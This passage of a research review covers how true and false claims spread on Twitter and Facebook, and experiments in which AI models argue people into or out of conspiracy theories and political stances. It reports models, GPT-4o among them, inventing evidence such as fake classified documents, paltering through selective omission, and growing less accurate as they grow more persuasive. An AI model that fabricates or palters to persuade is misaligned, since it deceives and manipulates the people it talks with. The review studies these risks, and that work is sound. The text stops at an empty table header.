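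This sample is the best evidence that fact-checkers' choices did not create the whole gap. But the software could find only stories that already had some following, and the largest true cascade in the sample had 128 people, so it can't be used to test the sixfold difference in speed at 1,500 people. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumors on Facebook, published by Adrien Friggeri and colleagues in 2014, found instead that true rumors got more shares each than false ones and that cascade depth hardly differed. Vosoughi and colleagues considered that sample too small and too early to be definitive.

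A later study shows that the answer depends heavily on who selects the tweets to be checked. In January 2021 Twitter began a pilot called Birdwatch, now Community Notes, in which volunteers could mark any tweet as misleading or not misleading and explain why. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022), in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, matched all the notes from the first 13 months to 15,256 tweets. Almost nobody outside the pilot saw the notes, so they can't have slowed the tweets much. Tweets marked as misleading averaged 1,478 retweets, and those marked not misleading averaged 2,478. After adjustment for the author's followers, verified status, account age and similar factors, misleading tweets got 36.62% fewer retweets.

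The volunteers checked posts from prominent accounts, while the professional fact-checkers whose work the 2018 study used had mostly checked rumors from small ones. The accounts the volunteers checked had about 40 times as many followers as those in the 2018 study, and 49% were verified, compared with 2%.

The Birdwatch result isn't necessarily correct, though. Volunteers marked only 872 tweets, fewer than 6%, as not misleading. Few people bother to label an ordinary accurate tweet, and volunteers who mark a tweet as accurate are probably defending a prominent one that others have attacked. The "true" group may therefore be full of unusually popular tweets, which is the selection problem in reverse. The verdicts are also less certain. When seven paid participants reviewed a sample of 300, their typical response matched 73% of the labels. Drolsbach and Pröllochs do not claim that their sample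 represents misinformation as a whole, and they measured the number of retweets but not their speed.

Retweets also varied with the kind of falsehood. Tweets that volunteers marked as factual errors, unverified claims or missing context got fewer retweets than tweets they considered accurate. Manipulated media got roughly 59% more and satire roughly 51% more, holding the other labels fixed. A single average for "misinformation" therefore hides these differences.

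### Comparing cascades of equal size

Large cascades tend to be deeper, broader and more viral in structure simply because they are large. If false claims have bigger cascades, their greater depth and breadth may just reflect that difference in size. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, tested this on the same Twitter data by matching each true cascade with a random false cascade of the same size and leaving out any that had no match. Almost all of the differences in structure disappeared. The difference in speed disappeared too, according to Orozco Camacho's slides summarizing the paper.

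This does not show that true and false news spread equally well, because a cascade's size depends on how readily people share the news. Comparing only cascades of equal size cannot show that false ones are usually larger. It also excludes false cascades of 5,000 or 40,000 people, since no true cascade was that large.

Juul explains in the slides for *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* why matching has this effect. In a simple model of contagion, each person who has shared a post either sets off another reshare or drops out. Let p be the chance that the next event is a reshare. A finished cascade of n people always contains n − 1 reshares and n dropouts, so any particular sequence of events that produces it has the probability

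p^(n − 1) × (1 − p)^n.

A post's infectiousness changes how often cascades of n people occur, but it changes the probability of every shape of that size by the same factor, whether the shape is a long chain or a single burst around the original poster. Among cascades of n people, each shape is therefore as likely for a very infectious post as for a weakly infectious one.

The effect on size is large. Suppose each person who shares one post sets off 0.5 further reshares on average, and each person who shares another sets off 0.85, the same 70% difference as in the earlier example. The second post is about twice as likely to end with exactly 10 people and nearly 50,000 times as likely to end with exactly 100. But 100-person cascades from the two posts would look the same.

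Juul and Ugander therefore concluded that true and false news spread in much the same way and differ mainly in basic infectiousness. Matching does not always remove the differences in shape. They remained when Juul and Ugander compared cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions, which suggests that people pass on petitions, for example, in a different way. The finding on true and false news casts doubt on some remedies. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* Ugander says that demoting well-connected accounts, or flagging posts that have passed through long chains, would slow true and false news equally. The useful target is the rate at which people pass false claims to one another.

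Matching also settles a worry about how accurately depth is measured. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, a 2024 paper, warns that researchers who reconstruct trees from incomplete platform data must make many assumptions, and that the potential for error grows with cascade size. The false cascades on Twitter were the large ones, so their reported depths are the least certain numbers in the study. Size can be measured without reconstruction, by counting the people who retweeted.

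Other comparisons give a mixed picture of speed. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) looked at posts about Chile's 2019 protests and the COVID-19 pandemic. False content took 2 hours to engage 3,000 Twitter users and true content took 6, even though true and false trees had similar average sizes of 485 and 457 people. The largest false tree had 3,570 people, so the threefold difference, like the sixfold one, probably depends on a few cases. *Network Inference from a Mixture of Diffusion Models for Fake News Mitigation* (2020), also using Twitter data, found longer average gaps between posts in fake cascades than in true ones, which seems like the opposite result.

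Both can be right. Pröllochs and colleagues calculated that false cascades in the 2018 data lasted about 150 hours on average from first tweet to last retweet, compared with 72 for true ones. A claim that spreads quickly on its first day and then keeps resurfacing for a week will have long average gaps between posts. False claims may therefore differ from true ones as much in how long they keep spreading as in how quickly they start.

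### A billion Facebook posts

Facebook records which copy of a post a person clicked on to reshare it, so researchers with access don't have to guess the shape of the resharing tree. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of academics and employees of Facebook's parent company, Meta, covers about a billion posts that US adults reshared at least once between July 1, 2020 and February 1, 2021. More than 110 million people had published or reshared them, according to the Annenberg School for Communication. To protect privacy, the team saw individual trees only for the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares, which were 1.2% of the posts but drew over half of the views.

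Here, posts that fact-checkers had rated false spread more slowly than other posts of exactly the same size. They gained fewer reshares at each step, took longer to grow, and traveled through longer and narrower chains. The pattern held for posts with fewer than 100 reshares. Large reshare trees from false posts averaged 682 reshares, compared with 919 for all large trees.

Juul and Ugander's result implies that if false posts on Facebook differed only in infectiousness, their trees should have had the same shape as other trees of the same size. The shapes differed, so something else must have been different too, most likely who started the trees. Brands, politicians and celebrities post from Pages, which can have unlimited followers and had about 18,000 on average. An ordinary user had about 500 friends and could have no more than 5,000. Pages started most of the large trees on Facebook,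 but users started 89% of the false ones.

Facebook's rules probably explain much of that. A Page whose posts fact-checkers rated false twice within 90 days lost visibility for its later posts, and so did a Group after three such ratings. Ordinary users faced no comparable penalty until after the study period. Anyone spreading falsehoods through the channels with the biggest audiences now risked losing visibility, which left the slower route from friend to friend. González-Bailón and colleagues call this an enforcement gap. They suggest checking whether the long, narrow chains disappeared after Facebook extended the penalties to users in 2021, which would be a good test of the explanation.

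In the same study, trees rated false tended to be larger than others with similar starting points, subjects and audiences. Apart from having been started by a Page, a false rating was the factor most strongly associated with size. So false posts spread less overall, but more than similar posts from similar accounts. This resembles the Twitter findings, where false claims spread further than true ones even though the people who spread them had fewer followers.

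### When the platform stepped in

Around the election, Facebook went beyond its ordinary rules with emergency measures that became known as "break the glass". One of them, the "virality circuit breaker", was meant to slow the viral spread of misinformation. González-Bailón and colleagues asked Meta for details but did not get them, so they pieced together a timeline from public reports. On that timeline, intervention was intense from October 9 to December 10, 2020, and again from January 1, 2021.

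Large false trees shrank by 36% on average, from 770 reshares before October 9 to 495 during the first intense period. Political trees shrank by 8% and all large trees by 2%. Views of large false trees fell from around 50 million a day in July to almost none just before the vote on November 3. They jumped the day after the election, declined again, and rose in December as Facebook withdrew the measures.

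The pattern is striking, but it does not come from an experiment. The decline began in July, months before the emergency measures, and the researchers can only infer that Facebook had already been tightening its moderation. They argue that interest in political claims should have grown as the election approached, so a loss of interest is unlikely to explain the collapse in false ones. The jump on November 4 came while the measures were still in force, which suggests that they were either poorly suited to the new claims or could not keep up with their number. The figures also depend on how quickly fact-checkers rated posts, because unchecked false posts were grouped with all other posts.

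This last problem affects the main comparison too. Fact-checkers had rated about 114,000 of the large trees false and only about 2,000 true, so the team compared false posts mostly with 12 million posts that nobody had rated. Some of those were false, and many were presumably not factual claims. Facebook also reduced the visibility of posts that fact-checkers rated false, so some of their slowness is an effect of the rating. The signals Facebook used to choose posts for checking probably favored those already reaching many people, which biases the comparison in the other direction. The two biases may not cancel out, and nobody can tell from these data how fast the same posts would have spread without moderation.

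Later work on X (formerly Twitter) supports the idea that intervention changes both how far posts spread and the pattern in which they spread. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* found that posts got considerably less engagement after a public correction appeared on them, and that the structure of their resharing cascades changed.

### What remains of the speed advantage

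The evidence that false claims spread further is stronger than the evidence that they spread faster. In the 2018 data, people were more likely to share false claims than true ones, and the cascades of false claims lasted longer and grew larger. The students' sample and the Facebook comparison of similar posts pointed the same way. The well-known factor of six comes from a narrow band of true cascades that were almost over, and it should not be applied to other platforms or to news in general.

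The underlying advantage of false news may also be fairly small. Everyone in a cascade except the original poster is there because of a retweet, so the totals in the 2018 study show how many further retweets each participant set off on average. The figure is 0.88 for true cascades and 0.98 for false ones, a difference of only 11%. Because both figures are close to 1, that difference makes the average false cascade five times as large as the average true one. The 11% difference is much smaller than the 70% difference in the odds of retweeting, perhaps because the people who spread falsehoods had fewer followers. A platform that cut the false figure from 0.98 to 0.88, by a label or a change in ranking, would remove most of the gap in reach, and Facebook in 2020 appears to have done more than that.

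A fair test would draw posts at random, fact-check all of them, and only then look at how they spread. This would take a lot of work because few posts spread widely. Among 10,000 randomly chosen Facebook posts that had been reshared, only about 120 would have 100 or more reshares, and many of those would not contain a claim to check. Drolsbach and Pröllochs describe collecting a representative sample of misinformation as an important but difficult task for future research.

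The datasets that compare true and false claims all end by February 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They measure falsehoods that people had already found worth repeating, so their averages may not apply to new ones that someone mass-produces. Cowen notes on Marginal Revolution that "Hillary Clinton is Satan" may have been a powerful rumor, but that does not mean a particular new rumor will do as well, and 2 + 2 = 5 would get few retweets. A false post has no advantage just because it is false, so the operator of a language model would still have to find the few falsehoods that people want to pass on.

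## AI arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conversation experiments measure belief, which reshare records do not. A person rates how likely a claim is to be true, talks with an AI that argues for or against it, and then rates the claim again. Researchers have run many of these experiments on conspiracy theories, which psychologists long treated as the standard example of belief that resists evidence. The usual explanation is that these theories satisfy a need for control or certainty, so facts do little to change believers' minds.

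### Talking believers out of a theory

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested their suspicion that many believers had never heard a good answer to their own arguments. They asked Americans to describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, which the participants rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who leaned toward believing their theory stayed in the study. In the first experiment, 60% of them, chosen at random, then discussed the theory with the AI, which was given their reasons and rating and told to "very effectively persuade" them against it. The rest discussed a neutral subject with the AI in the same format. The conversations had three rounds and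 took 8.4 minutes on average, and the participants knew they were talking to an AI.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more after the debunking conversation than after the neutral one. Of the people who had the debunking conversation, 27.4% ended below 50, compared with 2.4% of those who had the neutral one. In a second experiment, with differently worded questions and no way to paste in text written by another AI, the difference was 12.3 points. In both experiments, belief fell by about a fifth after the debunking conversation. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and their belief had not risen again. Although 14% of participants did not return for the follow-up, the effect would still have been 12.7 points if all of them had gone back to their original belief.

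The conversations also lowered belief in political theories, by 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and by 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19. Belief fell less, by 5.8 points, among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, and that estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be close to zero. Belief fell more among people with greater trust in AI or institutions, so the conversations were less effective for some of those who might need them most.

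A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The sample was 128 claims, so the actual rate of false claims could still be as high as about 2%.

By mid-June 2026 the journal *Science* had attached an expression of concern to the article. As Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers' published code did not apply the same screening rules as the manuscript, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data, in which the main analyses cover 2,044 people instead of the original 2,190. The corrected data still show the drop of about 20% and its persistence over two months, but the detailed figures above come from the original version, and some may have changed slightly.

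Brendan Nyhan, whose early work had suggested that corrections could backfire, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the 2024 article's results in two experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). This independent check is valuable because the team behind the article also took part in most of the later trials.

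One of those trials addressed a belief closely tied to party loyalty. In two experiments before the 2024 election, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026, *Dialogues on Democracy*) recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One version of the AI tailored its arguments to each person's information, and the other to their values. Both lowered confidence in the claims compared with an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and neither did significantly better than the other. The people who denied the 2020 result most strongly changed most, which is encouraging, although they also had the most room to change.

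Conversations with an AI reduced belief even in antisemitic conspiracy theories, which are centuries old and mixed up with prejudice. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organization that campaigns against antisemitism, supported a trial with 1,224 US adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports that participants either had a debunking conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an unrelated conversation with it, or only read a notice that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The notice is a useful comparison because people might back away from a belief just because an authority disapproves of it. The debunking conversation lowered belief substantially compared with both alternatives. It also made people who had started out unfavorable toward Jews more favorable, although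 the AI's instructions were to argue about the theory.

All of these trials suggest that the AI persuaded people mainly with facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025), in *Just the facts*, tested eight variants of the debunking conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect held up in most of them. ADL attributes this effect mainly to the factual content of the AI's replies. Who delivers the facts seems to matter less. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found in an experiment with 955 people that the method still worked when participants thought the AI was a human expert. The method also works on new theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports on 789 US adults who talked with a model in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when a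 debunker had little settled evidence to use.

### The same model on the other side

If facts persuade people, an AI arguing for a true claim should have an advantage over one arguing for a false claim. The trials above can't test this because the AI always argued against the conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues therefore had a model argue both sides, and called arguing someone into a conspiracy theory "bunking". The July 2026 version of their paper covers four studies and 3,996 people, while an earlier version covered the first three studies and 2,724 people.

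Participants picked a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for believing it and for doubting it. A language model checked that they were undecided, and the researchers kept only those who rated the theory between 25 and 75 on the 100-point scale. Each participant was then randomly assigned to hear arguments for or against the theory, and could send up to ten messages. The researchers chose undecided people because believers and skeptics differ in many other ways. If believers had heard only arguments against a theory and skeptics only arguments for it, the researchers could not have separated the effect of the argument from the kind of person hearing it.

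The first study used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and instructions that allowed it to invent evidence. Arguing against conspiracy theories lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for them raised it by 13.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Given these results, truth is unlikely to have had an advantage of more than about one point. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behavior rose from 49% to 99% after the AI cited supposed classified documents and laboratory tests. The participant wrote that people needed to stand up and demand help.

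Arguing against a conspiracy theory (debunking) shifted 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for one (bunking) did so for only 8%. Small shifts were more common after bunking, and averages don't show this difference. Costello and colleagues think bunking often persuaded people that a theory might have something to it, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon theirs. They raise the possibility that truth has an advantage in producing large or lasting changes. Part of the difference could come from the scale, though, because someone who starts at 55 can fall by 55 points but rise by only 45, and someone who starts at 65 cannot rise by 40.

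The effects also varied by subject.

| Theory | People | Rise after bunking | Fall after debunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy assassination | 178 | 13.8 | 14.3 |
| COVID-19 | 101 | 20.5 | 17.5 |
| US election manipulation | 56 | 13.6 | 5.6 |
| 9/11 as an inside job | 43 | 19.2 | 26.0 |

These groups are small. The fall for election theories could easily be zero, and the fall for 9/11 theories could be from 13 to 39 points. Only the large Kennedy group gives a fairly precise estimate, and there the two sides were almost equal.

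The second study repeated the experiment with the ordinary GPT-4o available to any software developer. OpenAI's safeguards made no noticeable difference. The model argued for conspiracy theories just as readily, raising belief by about 12 points when arguing for them and lowering it by about 13 when arguing against them.

### What an instruction to be accurate changed

The third study kept the ordinary GPT-4o and the same two goals but added the truth constraint, which applied even when the model argued for something that never happened. Bunking now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0.

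To check whether the model followed its instructions, the researchers had GPT-4 split each AI reply into factual claims. A model from the search company Perplexity then looked up each claim online and scored it from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true). It scored 95,705 claims across the three studies, about 40 per conversation.

| Study | Average accuracy, bunking | Average accuracy, debunking |
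|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 70 | 79 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 77 | 89 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o with the truth constraint | 90 | 91 |

Without the constraint, the model made less accurate claims when arguing for a conspiracy theory than when arguing against one, but it changed people's beliefs just as much. In the first study, 19.7% of the claims for conspiracy theories scored below 40 for accuracy, or roughly eight in a typical conversation, compared with 10.0% of the claims against them. So the model, when permitted to invent evidence, did so even when defending the truth. Its claims appear much less accurate than those in the 2024 trial, although a human fact-checker's ratings and an automated score are not directly comparable. The constraint almost eliminated the accuracy gap, which implies that many of the false claims in the earlier studies were not honest mistakes, since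 the model could leave them out when told to.

Refusal explains part of the constraint's effect. Under the constraint, the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the bunking conversations. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model often began by defending the theory but ended by arguing against it as it laid out accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points on average in these conversations, as much as in a successful debunking. Belief rose by 4.6 points on average across all the bunking conversations, so it must have risen by about 8 in the other 85%. The ordinary model's bunking raised belief by about 12 points, so refusals and weaker arguments each account for roughly half of the drop from 12 points to 4.6.

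The paper also makes a more direct comparison between debunking conversations about theories the model would have been willing to promote and bunking conversations in which it complied. Bunking was 3.2 points weaker, which also puts its effect at about 8 points. The earlier version's statement that bunking was 67% weaker than in the second study, even when the model complied, is inconsistent with that estimate. It would put the effect in those conversations at about 4 points, and the average including refusals at little more than 1.

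The remaining 8 points show how much a persuader can achieve by paltering, which means misleading people without lying. For example, a US House committee concluded in 1979 that President Kennedy was probably the victim of a conspiracy. A chatbot could report this accurately but omit that the conclusion relied heavily on a sound recording, and that a panel of scientists rejected the analysis of that recording in 1982. Costello and colleagues found signs of paltering even in the studies without the constraint, where most of the bunking model's claims were accurate. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 13.4 points in the first study, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third.

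This limits accuracy checks, because software that scores claims one by one can catch an invented document but not missing context. Also requiring models to mention the strongest evidence against their position might reduce paltering further, but these studies did not test that.

Costello and colleagues present the truth constraint as a proof of concept, not as protection against a determined propagandist, who would leave the instruction out. In their fourth study, which used 2026 models from four companies, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for conspiracy theories. GPT-4o had readily done so, so OpenAI's models had evidently changed.

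### Correcting the AI, and rating it

The researchers could not ethically leave people with new false beliefs. After bunking, participants read that the AI might have misled them and answered questions to confirm they understood. They then talked with a second AI, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut every false claim in it. This lowered belief from its peak by 17.7 points in the first study and 14.6 in the second. Both groups ended a few points below where they started.

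This is encouraging evidence that such beliefs can be corrected, but few real corrections happen under these conditions. The second AI arrived within minutes, knew exactly what the first had claimed, and spoke to people who had just learned of the deception. Some people may also have lowered their ratings because they felt foolish or because the researchers had made the right answer obvious. The correction left people believing more strongly than debunking alone would have. In the first study, the corrected group ended about 5 points below its starting level, compared with about 12 points for the group that talked only to the debunking AI.

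Participants also rated the AI, and in the first two studies they preferred the version that had misled them. In the first study, people gave the bunking AI 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, and the debunking AI 5.14. They rated the bunking AI's arguments as stronger and found it more collaborative, but judged the two about equally biased. Trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after bunking and by 0.37 after debunking. Costello and colleagues suggest that an unexpected claim feels more informative, which is similar to the novelty explanation for false news on Twitter. Debunking was also the less pleasant task, because it meant contradicting a theory that the participant had picked as half credible.

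The July 2026 paper is inconsistent about which AI participants preferred. Its abstract and discussion describe a preference for the bunking AI, but its pooled analysis of all four studies favors the debunking AI, and the paper does not explain the reversal. The third study is unlikely to be the cause, because its participants still found the bunking AI slightly more informative and collaborative. Participants may have liked the newer models in the fourth study much more as debunkers, or the analysis may have a scale reversed. Until this is resolved, the finding that people prefer the bunking AI can be relied on only for GPT-4o.

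### How much the design can support

The 2024 trial had a group that chatted about something else. The later paper's main comparison did not, because it set bunking against debunking. That leaves one thing unmeasured, which is how far people's ratings would have drifted after any conversation at all. Let b be the true effect of bunking, d the true effect of debunking, and s the drift, counted as positive if ratings rise. Then

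observed rise = b + s, and observed fall = d − s.

Adding the two measured changes cancels the drift, so the studies measure the total distance between the groups well. In the first study, it is 13.6 + 12.1 = 25.7 points. How that distance divides between bunking and debunking depends on the drift, s. If ratings tend to rise by 2 points regardless, the true effects are 11.6 for bunking and 14.1 for debunking, which gives truth a modest advantage. If they tend to fall by 2 points, the effects are 15.6 and 10.1, and falsehood has the advantage. In the 2024 trial, belief fell by 1% to 3% after the neutral conversation, but those participants were believers, whose ratings had more room to fall, so undecided people may not drift the same way.

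The effect of the truth constraint is more certain. Bunking and debunking would have been equally strong in the third study only if ratings had fallen by 3.2 points regardless of the conversation. If the same drift applied to the first study, bunking there would have beaten debunking by 7.9 points. With or without this drift, the balance moved about 8 points toward debunking between the first study and the third. The studies ran one after another on different groups of people, so something else may have differed between them. But a difference in recruitment could explain the shift only if it weakened bunking by two-thirds and left debunking almost unchanged.

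Choosing undecided participants also limits what these experiments can show. Most people would not rate their belief that the Moon landing was faked between 25 and 75, and the experiments cannot show how far an AI could move someone who firmly rejects the idea. Each participant also chose a conspiracy theory they found partly believable, which gave the bunking AI a receptive listener and perhaps a stronger case. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some conspiracy theories are true, and treat the category as a stand-in for claims with little evidence. But a theory that sounds half plausible to a thoughtful person may have more real evidence than a flat Earth does, which would help the model argue for it honestly. This may partly explain why the truth-constrained model still persuaded people.

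Nobody knows whether beliefs produced by bunking (arguing for a conspiracy theory) would last. The researchers corrected them immediately, so their durability can't be compared with that of debunking, whose effects lasted two months in the 2024 trial. In each of the first three studies, people generally inclined toward conspiracy theories responded less to debunking, relative to bunking. An AI that persuades the average undecided person equally in both directions could therefore still push conspiracy-inclined people further toward belief over many conversations.

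Other researchers have looked for a truth advantage in subjects where the facts are easier to check, such as politics and reasoning questions, and some of their results differ from these.

### Believing a theory and sharing it

In the fourth study, debunking changed mock social media posts far more than bunking did. If real posts followed the same pattern, an AI that talked equal numbers of people into and out of a theory would reduce the number of posts supporting it.

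Reputation is one possible explanation. Costello and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Sacha Altay, Anne-Sophie Hacquin and Hugo Mercier, who found that people mostly avoid sharing false news because it hurts their reputation. Someone who now thinks a theory is 70% likely may still not want to post it under their own name, while someone who no longer believes it has good reason to stop posting it.

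Participants' starting beliefs could also produce such a pattern without truth having any special power. Suppose people post in support of a theory once their belief passes some threshold. Suppose also that belief before the conversation follows a bell curve with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 12 points, about what the first study implies, and that bunking raises everyone's belief by 13.6 points while debunking lowers it by 12.1.

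| Belief needed to post | Would post before | After debunking | After bunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 89% | 60% | 99% |
| 70 | 11% | 1% | 45% |

With a low threshold for posting, almost everyone would post already, so bunking can add little and debunking has three times the effect. With a high threshold, hardly anyone would post to begin with, and bunking has the larger effect. Both rows start from the same changes in belief, so the asymmetry in the mock posts may depend on how readily people share, and a mock post has no consequences for the person sharing it. On a real account, with friends and colleagues reading, the threshold is probably higher, which would favor bunking unless concern for their reputation kept newly persuaded people from posting at all.

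Survey answers about sharing provide some evidence of real behavior. Mohsen Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2020 that the political news articles people said they would share in surveys tended to be the ones that users actually shared on Twitter. But that finding concerns which articles are popular, not whether a person posts differently just after changing their mind. To test that, researchers would have to follow people's real accounts after they talked with a bunking or a debunking AI. For bunking, this would conflict with the researchers' duty to correct participants at once.

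The mock posts also do not contradict the finding that false claims spread further than true ones on Twitter. That finding came from comparing retweets of different claims, most of which were already circulating when fact-checkers checked them. The posts in the fourth study came from people who had just discussed a single theory at length and may have had little desire to share it. A striking rumor can be more shareable than a dull truth even though talking someone out of the rumor affects their posts more than talking them into it. The net effect on what circulates would then depend on how many people have each kind of conversation.

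## Accuracy and persuasion in politics, reasoning questions and short messages

Conspiracy theories are an unusual test of whether truth helps a persuader, because hardly anyone can check the facts of the Kennedy assassination in the middle of a conversation. Similar tests on political opinions, questions with known answers and short written messages have produced differing results. These results are hard to compare partly because "truth" can refer to the conclusion or to the evidence, and a persuader can support a true or false conclusion with either accurate or invented evidence. The truth advantage is about conclusions. In politics, researchers can usually check only the evidence, because the conclusion is often that the government should do something.

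### Why the more persuasive models were less accurate

The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In it, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political stances. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

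The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to see what made the models persuasive. A search-enabled model then scored the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its scores closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
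|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Scoring model that picked the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Extra training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, possibly zero | +4.9 |

The scoring model was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Giving a model personal information about the listener added only 0.4 points, and appeals to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than replies from a model told only to be persuasive.

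Hackenburg and colleagues trace much of the variation to the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, when told to use facts, made more than 25 claims per conversation, 62% of them accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, 78% of them accurate. With the instruction to use facts, people received about twice as many accurate claims (at least 15 instead of at most 8) and more than four times as many inaccurate ones (at least 9 instead of about 2). A model asked for that many facts probably uses the well-documented ones first and then adds less well-supported ones.

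The inaccurate claims may have persuaded people, or they may have been a by-product of the model saying more. The researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make information up. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. This is a weak test because the instruction barely changed what the model wrote. In conversations with ten claims each, the increase amounts to one extra false claim in every four conversations. A broader analysis across all the conditions is more convincing. It found that the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. False claims therefore seem to have persuaded people about as much as true ones.

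Accuracy still suffers, because someone who wants to persuade as much as possible will want the model to make more claims. The researchers estimated that combining the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The model would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%, so a listener would hear nearly seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

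The best evidence that quantity itself persuades comes from the experiments with canvassers and debaters, in which an AI limited to human speed and length lost its lead. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, but the gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would have added only about half a point, so this result is also consistent with quantity persuading.

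More persuasion doesn't have to mean less accuracy. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) checked 12,681 claims from 1,448 persuasive conversations, about nine per conversation, and rated 95.7% of them accurate using the same cutoff of 50. A different checking procedure may explain some of the gap between 81% and 95.7%. But these conversations averaged more claims than those in the 2025 study, so a model can evidently supply a fair number of facts without getting many wrong.

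### Arguing for candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a companion study that *Nature* published the same day, tested persuasion about candidates instead of policies. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, participants talked with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The study also tested persuasion about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics.

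*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025), a commentary on both studies, reports samples of more than 5,800 people for the elections and 500 for the ballot measure. The AI moved opinions on a specific issue by about 10 points and opinions of candidates by several points less. An AI praising a national candidate persuaded only people who had initially opposed that candidate, and it had the least effect in the United States, where opinions were most polarized. Even so, the effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements.

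The AI persuaded with facts here as well, and became much less persuasive when the researchers told it not to use any. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-wing ones. Nature Asia (2025) quotes the political communication researchers Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who say that this happened even though the models had been told to be truthful. Their explanation is that persuasive AI can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". An instruction to be truthful greatly reduced false claims in the conspiracy experiments, but it can only stop a model from saying what it recognizes as false, and can't correct errors learned in training. The difference could also arise because the automated fact-checker was harder on one side's claims.

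Argyle reports that false information persuaded people as well as true information did in both studies. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain says that neither study found false information more persuasive, but that models tended to produce more of it as they became more persuasive. Participants volunteered and knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may differ in a real campaign.

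### Paying people to get the answer right

Quiz questions allow a direct test of the truth advantage because their answers are right or wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online, 888 of whom took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone. Others chatted during each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

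People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. A second study used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, instead of Claude, and some of the questions were different. People who took that quiz alone got 75.3% right. The last two columns of this table give the results as shares of the answers that the persuader could have changed.

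| Persuader | Gain from arguing for right answers (points) | Loss from arguing for wrong answers (points) | Net share of wrong answers corrected | Net share of right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
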